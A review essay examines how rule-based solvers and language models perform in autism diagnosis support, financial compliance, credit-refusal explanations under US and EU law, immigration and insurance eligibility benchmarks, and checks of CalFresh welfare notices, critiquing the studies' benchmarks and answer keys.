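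Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured diagnostic accuracy in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Their tool uses BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, to label sentences in a child's records with the seven criteria for autism in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The tool then counts the criteria and applies a fixed rule to suggest a decision. The display underlines the labelled sentences and shows the counts, so a clinician can see both the suggested decision and the evidence for it.

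The 21 clinicians each judged four real cases, two with the tool and two without. They were right in 57% of decisions with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was somewhat higher with the tool (1.33 versus 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, p = 0.058) and was about as high when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

Experience seemed to matter. Trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions when the tool was right, but in none of four when it was wrong. For fully trained clinicians, the figures were 9 of 16 and 4 of 6. These numbers are very small, and the researchers deliberately included cases that the tool got wrong. The experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the suggestion.

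One case shows how a visible explanation can mislead. The tool wrongly suggested that a child called River did not have autism, and four of the six clinicians who used it made the wrong decision, compared with three of six without it. These errors occurred even though the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that River had autism. The tool decides by counting criteria, so a wrong "no" means it labelled too few. The behaviours it missed would have been in sentences it had not underlined, where a clinician checking its evidence was least likely to look.

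## Finance: compliance checks, credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

Much of financial regulation consists of exact thresholds, such as the amount of capital an insurer must hold, and solvers handle such rules well. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) combines a language model with the solver Z3 to analyse penalties from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, which regulates banks and insurers. The model first picks out the legal provisions that a penalty notice cites. Software retrieves their text and searches a database of 3,753 provisions for related ones. The model then writes the law and the facts of the case as logical constraints for the solver.

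### An insurer short of capital

One of the cases concerns a life insurer. The law sorts insurers into four levels by the ratio of their own capital to their risk capital, an amount that reflects the risks they have taken on. Insurers with a ratio of 200% or more are in level 1 and need no corrective measures. Level 3 runs from 50% up to 150%. This insurer had a ratio of 111.09%, which put it in level 3, where the constraints are

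$$\text{corrected} \Leftrightarrow \text{plan submitted} \land \text{plan executed} \land \text{person removed} \land \text{assets approved}$$

$$(\text{level} = 3) \land \lnot\,\text{corrected} \rightarrow \text{penalty}$$

The insurer therefore has to submit and execute an improvement plan, remove a responsible person and obtain approval for certain asset deals. According to the facts the model extracted, the insurer had submitted a plan but not executed it.

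The system checks for a breach by adding the statement that there is no penalty. Z3 finds that the law, the facts and this statement cannot all be true, so the insurer is in breach. Z3 also lists the conflicting constraints, here the capital level, the penalty conditions and the level 3 measures, so an auditor knows where to look.

### The smallest change that removes the penalty

Next, the system looks for a way to comply. It treats the law as a set of hard constraints, which Z3 must satisfy, and each fact as a soft constraint, which Z3 may break at a cost. With wᵢ as the cost of changing fact i, and λᵢ equal to 1 if Z3 changes that fact and 0 if it does not, Z3 minimises

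$$\sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

Each change normally carries a penalty of 1, so the best solution changes the fewest facts. For the insurer, Z3 changes only one fact, "plan executed", from false to true.

This solution assumes, without saying so, that a responsible person has been removed and that asset deals have been approved. Under the constraints above, an insurer in level 3 avoids a penalty only if both are true. The model extracted neither fact, and the system lets Z3 choose any value for a missing fact, so Z3 sets both to true without counting them as changes. If neither has happened, the insurer could carry out its plan and still be in breach. The system could prevent this misunderstanding by listing the assumptions along with the change.

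The smallest change can also be expensive. If the insurer raised its own capital from 111.09% to 200% of its risk capital, it would move to level 1 and avoid the penalty. This is also a single change, so if every change has the same weight, Z3 ranks it equally with the plan. Hsia and colleagues allow different weights, which could reflect money or time, but someone has to choose them.

A language model then puts the result into plain language, and this step also needs checking. The paper's sample sentence, that the company "failed to submit a remediation plan within the statutory period", would be false for this insurer, which submitted its plan but did not carry it out.

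### Tests on 87 penalty cases

Hsia and colleagues tested the system on 87 real penalty cases, which averaged about 13 variables and 31 constraints each. Reviewers judged the model's constraints correct in 75 cases, or 86.2%, and had the model revise the rest. Common errors included leaving out affected clients and writing constraints that contradicted one another.

The test's main limit is that every company in it had already received a penalty. If the solver finds no breach, the system treats the constraints as wrong and has the model rewrite them until the solver finds one. If the model mistakenly set the upper limit of level 3 at 250%, the solver would still find this insurer in breach, so the mistake would pass the automatic check. But the solver would also wrongly find a healthy insurer with a ratio of 220% in breach. Only a test that included compliant companies could show how often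 the system wrongly reports a breach.

The researchers also asked the language model to list the violations in each case without the solver. It listed 6.4 on average, compared with 5.1 for the solver. In the life insurer's case, its extra items included uncertainty about a planned share placement, which is a financial risk but not a breach of the law. The paper does not report how many items on either list were correct across all 87 cases.

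Another test asked whether a company could avoid the penalty if some facts were different. The researchers made this impossible in 24 of the 87 cases by adding contradictory constraints. The solver scored 100%, but its own output served as the answer key. The language model alone was right in 29 of the 87 cases, and it wrongly called compliance impossible in 50 of the 63 cases where a solution existed. Answering "possible" every time would have scored 72%, so the model was a very weak baseline. The solver was also hundreds of times faster, at 0.004 seconds per case, but that excludes the roughly 37 seconds the model takes to write the constraints.

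### Checking credit predictions against rules

The insurer's obligations come from a statute, but lenders use patterns in past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs* (Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino, 2025) tries to explain such predictions with rules. The method's name refers to the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions.

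In this system, a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, predicts whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk. A rule engine compares the prediction with 15 hand-written rules, and software fills in a template to produce the explanation. No language model is involved in the decision or the wording, but Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino suggest adding one later to express the reasons more naturally.

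The paper tests the system on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, using 700 for training and 300 for testing, and reports 97% accuracy. Standard classifiers usually classify about three-quarters of these applicants correctly, and the paper does not explain why a forest with default settings did so much better.

The system should issue a warning or ask for more information when a prediction conflicts with the rules, but all 300 predictions agreed with them, so the test never exercised this safeguard. At 97% accuracy, about nine of those predictions were wrong despite agreeing with the rules.

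One likely reason is that the rules contradict one another. One rule classifies young applicants with long loans as high risk, while another classifies anyone with a loan longer than 12 months as low risk. A 22-year-old who wants a five-year loan meets both conditions, so one of the rules will support the forest's prediction whether it is high risk or low risk. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that the system cannot yet handle conflicting rules. In a follow-up, Hakizimana describes an extended version that deals with uncertainty, but reports only early results.

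The rules may also differ from what the forest learned. In one example, the explanation for a "good credit" prediction lists a term of more than 12 months in the applicant's favour. ExplainedAI, a demonstration site at Tampere University, shows three rules for bad credit that a program learned from the same dataset. Two of them combine a term of 15.5 months or more with other problems, such as unemployment. If the forest learned the same pattern, it may have counted a long term against the applicant, and the explanation would then reverse the term's actual effect.

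The paper does not make clear whether the rules influence the decision. In one part, the rule engine checks a prediction that the forest has already made, but in the pseudocode, the reasoning comes first and feeds into the prediction.

### Reasons for refusal in US law

People who are refused a loan usually depend on the lender to tell them why. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 common reasons and leaves space for another, according to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials*.

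In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders may not rely on a form's checklist of reasons if those reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit, even when they use AI. A lender with a complex model therefore may not simply tick whichever reason seems closest.

That guidance now has less official support. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists an earlier circular, from 2022, on refusals based on complex algorithms as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The CFPB has also marked its web page for the 2023 circular as archived, but this does not withdraw the circular. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau made the withdrawals partly because guidance is not binding and creates no substantive rights. By that logic, withdrawing guidance does not remove any duties. The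 Act and Regulation B still require reasons, but the bureau has said it is reducing its enforcement activities.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case on this right, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her equal weight.

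In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must allow the person to understand which data the company used and to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. The Court also held that if the real result differed from the one the claimant received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

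Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a system's help. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's standard should also apply to Article 86.

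In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The sensitive uses include assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

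However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. In addition, the Act applies to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts the systems private lenders use today, so Article 86 may do little for loan applicants before December 2027.

### Testing one credit explanation

In an example from Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino, the stated reasons for a "bad credit" prediction are that the applicant has "multiple financial obligations" and that the purpose of the loan is risky, both "based on banking laws".

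Under US law, these reasons would probably not be specific enough, because the applicant does not learn which obligations or which purpose counted against them. The first reason also appears to be wrong. It comes from a field called "other debtors", which in German Credit records whether the loan has a co-applicant or guarantor. The paper suggests that the applicant could improve their chances by clearing existing debts, but that would not change this field. One of ExplainedAI's rules treats the lack of a guarantor as a warning sign.

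The GDPR requires the lender to explain the procedure it actually applied. If the forest makes the decision and the rules only check it, the rules are not that procedure. The phrase "banking laws" is also misleading, because an applicant could wrongly conclude that a statute required the refusal, when the rules are general principles about credit risk that someone wrote by hand. To satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act, the lender would also have to explain the system's role, for example whether a loan officer could overrule it.

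The applicant might learn more from knowing what would have changed the result. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, suggests that such explanations could fit the Court's ruling. If rules made the decision, the method that Hsia and colleagues used for the insurer could find these changes. Suppose a lender refuses applicants under 25 who want long loans, and a 24-year-old applies for a five-year loan. Either a shorter loan or a higher age would reverse the decision. Applicants can't change their age, so a programmer might reasonably stop the solver from changing it. The applicant would then learn that she could apply again for a shorter loan, but not that her age had counted against her, which she needs to know to contest the refusal.

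Other rules in the system also use personal characteristics, favouring applicants with certain marital statuses and those who are not foreign workers, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. An auditor can find this problem by reading the rules, whereas the same preference in the forest could be spread across 100 trees.

### When a surrogate supplies the reasons

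A lender could instead keep a complex model and use a surrogate to give the reasons for its decisions. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applications and the surrogate agrees with it on 95% of all 10,000. The 500 disagreements could all be among the refusals, and the surrogate would then have approved half of the people who are owed an explanation. Lenders therefore need to measure the surrogate's fidelity separately for refusals.

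If the surrogate would have approved an applicant whom the model refused, its rules cannot explain the refusal. The lender is then in a similar position to Dun & Bradstreet, which gave CK a favourable score after an unfavourable assessment. Reasons taken from the surrogate would fail both the US requirement that reasons be accurate and the GDPR requirement that they describe what the lender actually did. The lender can detect these cases by comparing the surrogate's output with the model's.

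A surrogate that reaches the same result for a different reason is harder to detect. The Court did not consider surrogates, and it allows companies to simplify, so a lender could argue that an approximate explanation is acceptable. That is reasonable if the surrogate leaves out minor factors, but not if it cites a factor that the model ignored. Suppose the surrogate attributes a refusal to a debt of €5,000, but the model still refuses the applicant when the lender reruns it with no debt. Either the debt did not matter or other factors were enough for a refusal without it, and the applicant needs to know what those factors were.

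Applicants cannot run this test themselves. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so she could check the company's explanation. The Court of Justice did not require such a list. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) suggest treating explanations of credit scores as a public good and creating an intermediary. With access to lenders' models, such a body could rerun a disputed application with one fact changed and report whether the decision was different.

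## Immigration and insurance eligibility: rules written by a model and run without it

Rerunning a disputed loan application is useful only if the system still behaves as it did on the day of the decision. That is hard to guarantee when every decision involves a language model, because the model's developer can change it. An alternative is to have a model draft the rules once, test them, and let a solver decide each case without the model. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes such a system, the Eligibility Module. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the system, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Aethis is also testing the system in UK immigration work, where it prepares assessments and solicitors make the decisions.

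### From a statute to a fixed set of rules

The model receives the law and official guidance with a label on each passage. It writes rules in a restricted language and cites the passage behind each one. Software checks that the cited passages exist. If a citation is missing or invalid, the software looks for the passage closest in meaning, which may be related but wrong.

Experts then write test cases with known answers, some about ordinary applicants and others about people who depend on a rare exemption. If the rules fail a test, the software reports which condition caused the failure and the model tries again. Rules that pass go to an SMT solver, which decides a case in under a millisecond.

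Simpson and colleagues guarantee only this last step. If the model overlooked or misread a provision, the solver will apply the mistake to every applicant.

### A requirement with nested exceptions

The paper concentrates on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One test uses an invented statute on spacecraft crews. A stands for having a pilot licence and at least 500 flight hours, B for being 60 or older, and C for an orbital mission. An applicant passes if

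$$(B \land \lnot C) \lor A$$

A 62-year-old without a licence therefore passes for a suborbital mission but not for an orbital one. The statute also exempts anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours, whatever the mission. With D for this exemption, the rule becomes

$$(B \land \lnot C) \lor D \lor A$$

Both applicants in the next table should pass. The last three columns show how many times out of three each model said so.

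| Applicant | Route that applies | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | D | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Simpson and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In exemption anchoring, the model gives too little weight to an exemption that is sufficient on its own when the main route fails. For example, the 59-year-old has no licence, but 1,000 hours are enough to qualify. In exception chain collapse, the model combines the levels wrongly. The orbital mission cancels the age exemption for the 60-year-old, who still qualifies by meeting the ordinary requirement. Opus may have treated the loss of the exemption as a reason to refuse.

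The solver cannot make either error when it applies the formula, because any one of the three routes satisfies it. Telling Opus in the prompt to consider each exemption independently did not work. Its wrongful refusals fell from 7 to 4 out of 68 cases, but it also approved 20 applicants who should have failed.

### What 225 correct answers prove

The main benchmark has 225 scenarios in four areas. The last column gives the March 2026 scores of the frontier models tested in each.

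| Area | Scenarios | Source of the rules | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK | 56 | UK nationality law and guidance | 100% |
| English language | 43 | UK forms and guidance | 100% |
| Spacecraft crews | 68 | Invented statute | 90% to 100% |
| Construction insurance | 58 | Invented policy, modelled on real clauses | 97% (GPT-5.4 only) |

The solver got all 225 right, but people wrote the rules for this benchmark by hand, so it does not test whether a model can draft them. Those same rules also served as the answer key, so the score measures agreement with them.

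The scenarios in the first area combine seven ages with three yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant passed the test, has a medical exemption or benefits from official discretion. A program calculated the correct answers from a formula that also exempts anyone under 18 or over 64. If the formula had mistakenly exempted everyone aged 60 or over, the solver would still have scored 56 out of 56, while a model that applied the law correctly would have lost a point for refusing a 64-year-old who met none of the other conditions. The area is also very easy, because only 3 of the 56 applicants should fail.

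Doake, an experienced immigration solicitor, checked the immigration rules, so such a mistake is less likely in them. No insurance specialist has checked the insurance rules, and Simpson, who wrote the scenarios, is not a lawyer.

One of 20 harder insurance scenarios added in April shows the risk. In it, property is damaged to reach a defective part on a £200 million project. The policy restores cover for such damage on projects worth at least £100 million, but under the encoded rules the claim fails at an earlier step. Three of the four model configurations answered "covered", and the paper counts all three as wrong. The answer key may well be right, because the policy's commentary mentions a gap in cover of this kind. But the paper treats disagreement with the solver as proof that the model is wrong, when a faulty rule could also cause it.

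A stronger test would compare the rules with someone else's decisions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that earlier projects checked executable rules against calculators, official code or the encodings themselves, but not against independent records of real outcomes. It also cites a study in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms, so even a careful expert's encoding is one of several possible readings.

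### Failures that disappeared within weeks

Simpson and colleagues repeated parts of the benchmark in April 2026 with the same prompt and the same model names.

| Model | Area | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 (96.6%) | 74 of 74 (100%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Insurance | 46 of 58 (79.3%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 (89.7%) | 67 of 68 (98.5%) |
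| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 (91.2%) | 60 of 68 (88.2%) |

The April insurance test added 16 scenarios to the original 58. One of GPT-5.4's two errors in March concerned a design defect on a £500 million project. The policy covers this damage on projects worth £500 million or more, but the model refused the claim at exactly £500 million and accepted it at £800 million. In April it accepted the claim at both values.

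OpenAI and Anthropic had announced no change to these models, but Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models had changed. The evidence for GPT-5.4 is weak because its answers vary between runs, so two errors could disappear by chance. The evidence for Opus is much stronger, because in March it failed the same seven spacecraft scenarios in all ten runs of each, and in April it failed only one scenario.

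A fault in the test software could also have produced a difference. Simpson and colleagues say they used the same software in both months, but they have corrected earlier results. GPT-5.3's score on 11 insurance scenarios rose from 27% to 64% after they found that the software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce.

Whatever the cause, the March test scores did not hold for long, which would have been a problem for an insurer that relied on them. GPT-5.3 could not be retested because OpenAI had withdrawn it by April.

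### Can a model draft the rules?

Aethis's tests on LegalBench, the collection that supplied the hearsay questions, come closer to answering this. The company's software drafted rules for nine tasks from their published descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted each case's facts for the solver, so these decisions did depend on a model. The table compares the results with direct answers on 949 cases.

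| Tasks | Cases | Rules and solver | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen by Aethis | 99 | 97.0% | 75.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| All nine | 949 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 62.7% |

The solver's overall lead over each model is statistically significant, but much of its lead over the two Claude models comes from the three chosen tasks. Simpson and colleagues chose these tasks because their rules combine several conditions, and refined the system's instructions on the full set of test cases, including the 99 reported here. For the random tasks, they set the reported cases aside until the end. On those cases, the solver got 8 more right than Sonnet and 13 more than Opus, and neither difference is significant.

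GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because of the prompt. On one contract task, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when the prompt included solved examples. Without them, its accuracy on the reported cases rose from 53.9% to 92.9%, compared with 97.4% for the solver.

These tasks have short rules, but drafting gets harder when exceptions are nested. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model draft trees showing which clause of a legal provision overrides which. Legally trained annotators accepted the structure of 40% of 200 sampled drafts without changes, but only 25% for text with two or more levels of exception. In a separate test, GPT-5.2's F1 score for attaching conditions to the right clause was 0.22 with no exceptions and 0.07 with at least two levels. The task is hard for people too. Before discussing their differences, pairs of annotators attached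 the exceptions in exactly the same way only 66% of the time.

Other results are also mixed. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which evaluators rated 60% of GPT-4's outputs as equal to or better than manual versions. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model recovered much of the structure of the GDPR's article on lawful data processing, but some of its simplifications and additions changed the scope of key terms.

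The model that might misapply an exception can therefore also leave it out of the rules. Suppose a draft of the spacecraft rule omits the condition about orbital missions:

$$B \lor D \lor A$$

Four true-or-false conditions give 16 combinations, and this draft gives the wrong answer only when an applicant is aged 60 or over, is on an orbital mission, and meets neither A nor D. The draft would pass any test suite that lacks such an applicant. Testing all 16 combinations is easy, but the insurance policy has 14 inputs, which give at least 16,384. A solver can help find the cases that matter by searching for inputs on which two independent drafts disagree, and an expert can then decide which draft is right.

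### Writing new rules for every case

DeonticBench tests rule writing without these safeguards. Dou and colleagues, academic researchers with no connection to Aethis, released it in April 2026. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks: 376 on income tax from SARA, 300 on airline baggage fees, 5,314 on state housing law and 242 on US immigration appeals. For each case, a model either answers directly or writes a complete Prolog program, which runs without being tested first. Models are tested with and without worked examples in the prompt.

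The next table gives results for two of the models on the hardest tasks. Each cell shows the scores for direct answers, Prolog without examples, and Prolog with examples, in that order. The first two rows show accuracy. The others show an average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 50%.

| Area | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 16%; 44%; 33% | 41%; 22%; 22% |
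| Baggage fees | 28%; 40%; 52% | 6%; 6%; 86% |
| Tax statements, true or false | 54%; 20%; 29% | 70%; 44%; 29% |
| Immigration appeals | 72%; 66%; 61% | 7%; 63%; 63% |
| Housing law | 18%; 41%; 47% | 32%; 45%; 43% |

Prolog improved both models' results on baggage fees and housing law but worsened them on true-or-false tax statements. The jump from 6% to 86% on baggage fees probably occurred because the same airline policy applies in every case, so Claude could copy rules from the worked examples. This supports writing rules once and reusing them. Models often fail when they have to find the right rule for each case. In the housing cases that three OpenAI models got wrong in every attempt, more than 93% of the errors came from a wrong rule.

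The scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary cases. To build the hard set, Dou and colleagues had three models write Prolog for every task and kept only the tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. This selection puts the Prolog conditions at a disadvantage and helps explain why many of the scores are worse than guessing. The margins of error are also wide, at around 15 percentage points for tax calculations.

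Some answer keys are also open to question. One question in the housing data is whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in a municipal court. The answer in the key is yes, but one of the two statutes supplied gives municipal courts this role in districts where no district court operates, so a careful reader might answer no. The researchers kept a reference program only if its output matched the key, so a program can pass without being right about the law, as with Aethis's perfect score.

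### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

On short rules, the advantage of using a solver seems to shrink as models improve. By April, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all matched Aethis's solver on the 74 insurance scenarios. On the full set of 94 hearsay questions, adding rules and a solver raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4%, but the stronger Opus 4.7 improved only from 83.0% to 86.2%.

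Better tools can also improve direct answers. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) lets models search the statute with text commands and run short Python calculations. On DeonticBench's hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The best Prolog score in the April tests was 46%. Weaker models often got worse. The smallest Qwen3.5 model tested fell from 34% to 11%, while the largest rose from 53% to 77%, the highest score of all.

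Comparing the two papers is risky, though, because GPT-5.1 scored 16% when it answered these tax questions directly in the April paper and 54% in the June one. That difference is larger than any model's gain from using the tools. The researchers turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning for the June tests, and other settings may have differed too.

Rules have kept their advantage longer on lengthy calculations. In Han and colleagues' tests on tax forms, programs that GPT-6 wrote in advance were far more accurate than its direct answers. Fixed rules also held up better when researchers altered familiar tax law. None of the tests of nested exceptions included a model as recent as GPT-6, so rules may now have a smaller advantage there than these figures suggest.

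### What fixed rules are worth at equal accuracy

Fixed rules give two applicants with the same recorded facts the same answer and change only when someone issues a new version, which is an advantage even over an equally accurate model. An organisation could get some of this stability by running an open-weight model on its own computers and never updating it, but it could not read the model's rules. Aethis's system shows which route an applicant satisfied or failed and quotes the clause behind it, so a solicitor can compare the rule with the clause and challenge the rule.

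Fixed rules also make errors easier to correct. Suppose a model and a set of rules each decide 10,000 applications and get 100 wrong. The model's errors may have little in common, so finding them could mean reviewing thousands of files. If the rules' errors all come from the missing condition about orbital missions, an official who discovers one can search for everyone aged 60 or over who applied for such a mission, fix the rule and rerun those cases. But until then, the rules will make the same mistake every time, while a model might get some of those cases right.

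These benefits depend on the facts to which the rules are applied. Aethis's 225 scenarios supply them as completed fields, but real applicants send letters, certificates and payslips. If a model extracts the facts from these documents, an unannounced change to the model can alter decisions even though the rules stay the same. An office would therefore need to store the extracted facts with each decision and regularly run a sample of old documents through the model again.

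## Welfare notices: checking whether an official explanation fits the law

Aethis decides each case with fixed rules, so the same rules can be used to explain the decision. People who lose welfare benefits get a letter that gives a reason, but they rarely have access to what made the decision, whether that was a model, older software or a caseworker with a checklist. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) uses rules and a solver to check whether the reason in the letter fits the law, without changing the decision.

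The work began as a master's thesis at the University of Maryland. Sunny and his adviser, Ido Sivan-Sevilla, developed it into a paper for FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Both versions concern CalFresh, California's branch of SNAP, the federal programme that helps low-income households buy food. A county that refuses, reduces or ends this aid must send the household a Notice of Action that includes the legal basis for its decision.

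### Two stores and a solver

The system keeps the law and the case apart. The first store, which the paper calls the TBox, holds an ontology of terms such as "gross income" and the rules that use them, and it stays the same for every case. The rules come from California's Manual of Policies and Procedures. Software splits the manual into provisions, picks out the important nouns and verbs, and merges terms that mean nearly the same thing. OpenAI's o1 then translates each provision into a formula, which the software stores with its section number. For the income limit in section 63-409.111, the formula is

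$$\text{GrossIncome} > \text{GrossIncomeLimit}(\text{HouseholdSize}) \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{Eligible}$$

The second store, the ABox, holds the claims in one case: the facts about the household, the county's decision and the reason in the notice. The same model translates the reason into the ontology's terms, so that different wordings produce the same formula. For instance, "Address on file belongs to another county" and "You must live in the county you file in" both become a condition that the county of residence and the county of application match. The software then fetches the rules that the reason relies on.

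Finally, the solver Z3 tests whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the decision can all be true together. If they can, the system accepts the notice as a lawful justification. Otherwise, it rejects the explanation, although the household may still be ineligible for another reason.

### A termination in San Diego

In 2020, San Diego County ended the CalFresh benefits of a man who lived alone. The county converted his pay from a part-time job at Target to a monthly figure of $728.11. He also received $1,950.30 a month in unemployment benefits, which brought his monthly income to $2,678.41. According to the notice, this exceeded the gross income limit for a household of one.

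The paper sets the limit at $2,082.00. The man's income is higher, so the rule makes him ineligible. This agrees with the termination, and the solver finds no conflict. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then change only the decision, to "eligible". The rule still requires him to be ineligible, so the solver reports that the statements cannot all be true.

This test misses two facts in the hearing decision, which the paper reprints. The county had used an income limit of $1,354, and the higher limit, 200% of the federal poverty level, applies to households in a special category called modified categorical eligibility. The man's income was above both limits, so the result is the same. With an income of $1,700, he would have been over one limit and under the other. Because the formula allows only one limit for each household size, the solver's verdict would depend on which figure was entered in the case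 store.

The other is whether unemployment benefits count as income, which was the issue in the appeal. The man accepted the county's figures but testified that someone had told him his benefits would not count. Without them, his income would have been far below either limit. A separate section of the manual does count them, so the hearing decision went against him. The solver never tested this point because it received the total of $2,678.41 as a fact.

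### Unsatisfiable cores

When statements conflict, the solver can also list the ones responsible, as it did for the Taiwanese insurer. This list, called an unsatisfiable core, is a subset of the statements that is enough to produce a contradiction. If the man's case is marked "eligible" and the solver has loaded rules on income, residency and student status, it can discard the last two rules and still find a contradiction. The income rule is therefore the only rule in the core. Since every rule carries its section number, the system can point a reviewer to section 63-409.111.

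A core is minimal if removing any statement from it would end the contradiction. The paper describes its cores as minimal, but according to Z3Prover's *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs*, Z3 minimises them only if a programmer turns that setting on. Otherwise, a core can include rules that have nothing to do with the conflict.

There can also be more than one minimal core. The thesis gives the example of a notice reading "Your income is too high and you did not provide proof of residency." If both claims are true and the decision is changed to "eligible", each rule alone contradicts the decision, and the solver may return only one. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla therefore treat a core as a short list of provisions to review, which may not include every rule the decision breaks.

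### Fifty decisions and their flipped copies

The main experiment used 50 decisions from California appeal hearings, ten in each of five categories. Each decision rested on a single provision. The researchers paired every decision with a copy with the outcome reversed, making 100 tests. The solver should accept the originals and reject the copies. For the copies, it should also name the provision behind the original notice.

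| Category | Originals accepted | Flipped copies rejected | F1 for naming the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Student status | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Resources, such as savings | 100% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Residency | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

The paper gives an overall accuracy of 97.7%. The system is clearly worse at naming the provision, though the F1 scores can be read in two ways. Each copy has one correct provision. If the core always includes it, as the text of the paper suggests, a score of 0.51 means that the system names about three provisions, one of them correct. If the system names only one provision each time, it is right in about half of the income cases. The thesis supports the second reading, because it describes the system returning a neighbouring clause instead of the one the county had cited. A lawyer preparing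 an appeal could work more easily with three candidate sections than with one wrong section.

The percentages in the table work out at 98 correct results out of 100, or 98.0%, not 97.7%. The 97.7% figure appears in the thesis, where it stands for 42 of 43 cases. All five F1 scores are also identical in the paper and the thesis, although the thesis calculated them from only three to five cases per category. Different test sets are very unlikely to give the same five scores to two decimal places, so the paper's table probably includes at least some results from the thesis.

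That would matter less if the older test were harder, and it did appear harder. The thesis compared the solver's verdicts with judges' rulings, including cases where judges had overturned the original decision. But one worked example casts doubt on what the solver was judging. The solver rejected a notice that gave excess income as the reason, even though the household's income of $2,015.13 was above the limit. Under the paper's definition, that notice is consistent with the law and should have passed. The rejection makes sense only if it meant that the household had failed the income test, which is a finding about eligibility rather than the explanation. The code and data are public, so someone could settle this by rerunning both experiments.

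### Why a flipped outcome is easy to catch

No county would send a flipped notice, which states that a person's income is over the limit and that they are therefore eligible. A program may also be able to pass the test without reading the reason, because people appeal against refusals, cuts and terminations. If all 50 original decisions went against the household, a program that rejected every notice with the outcome "eligible" would score 100%.

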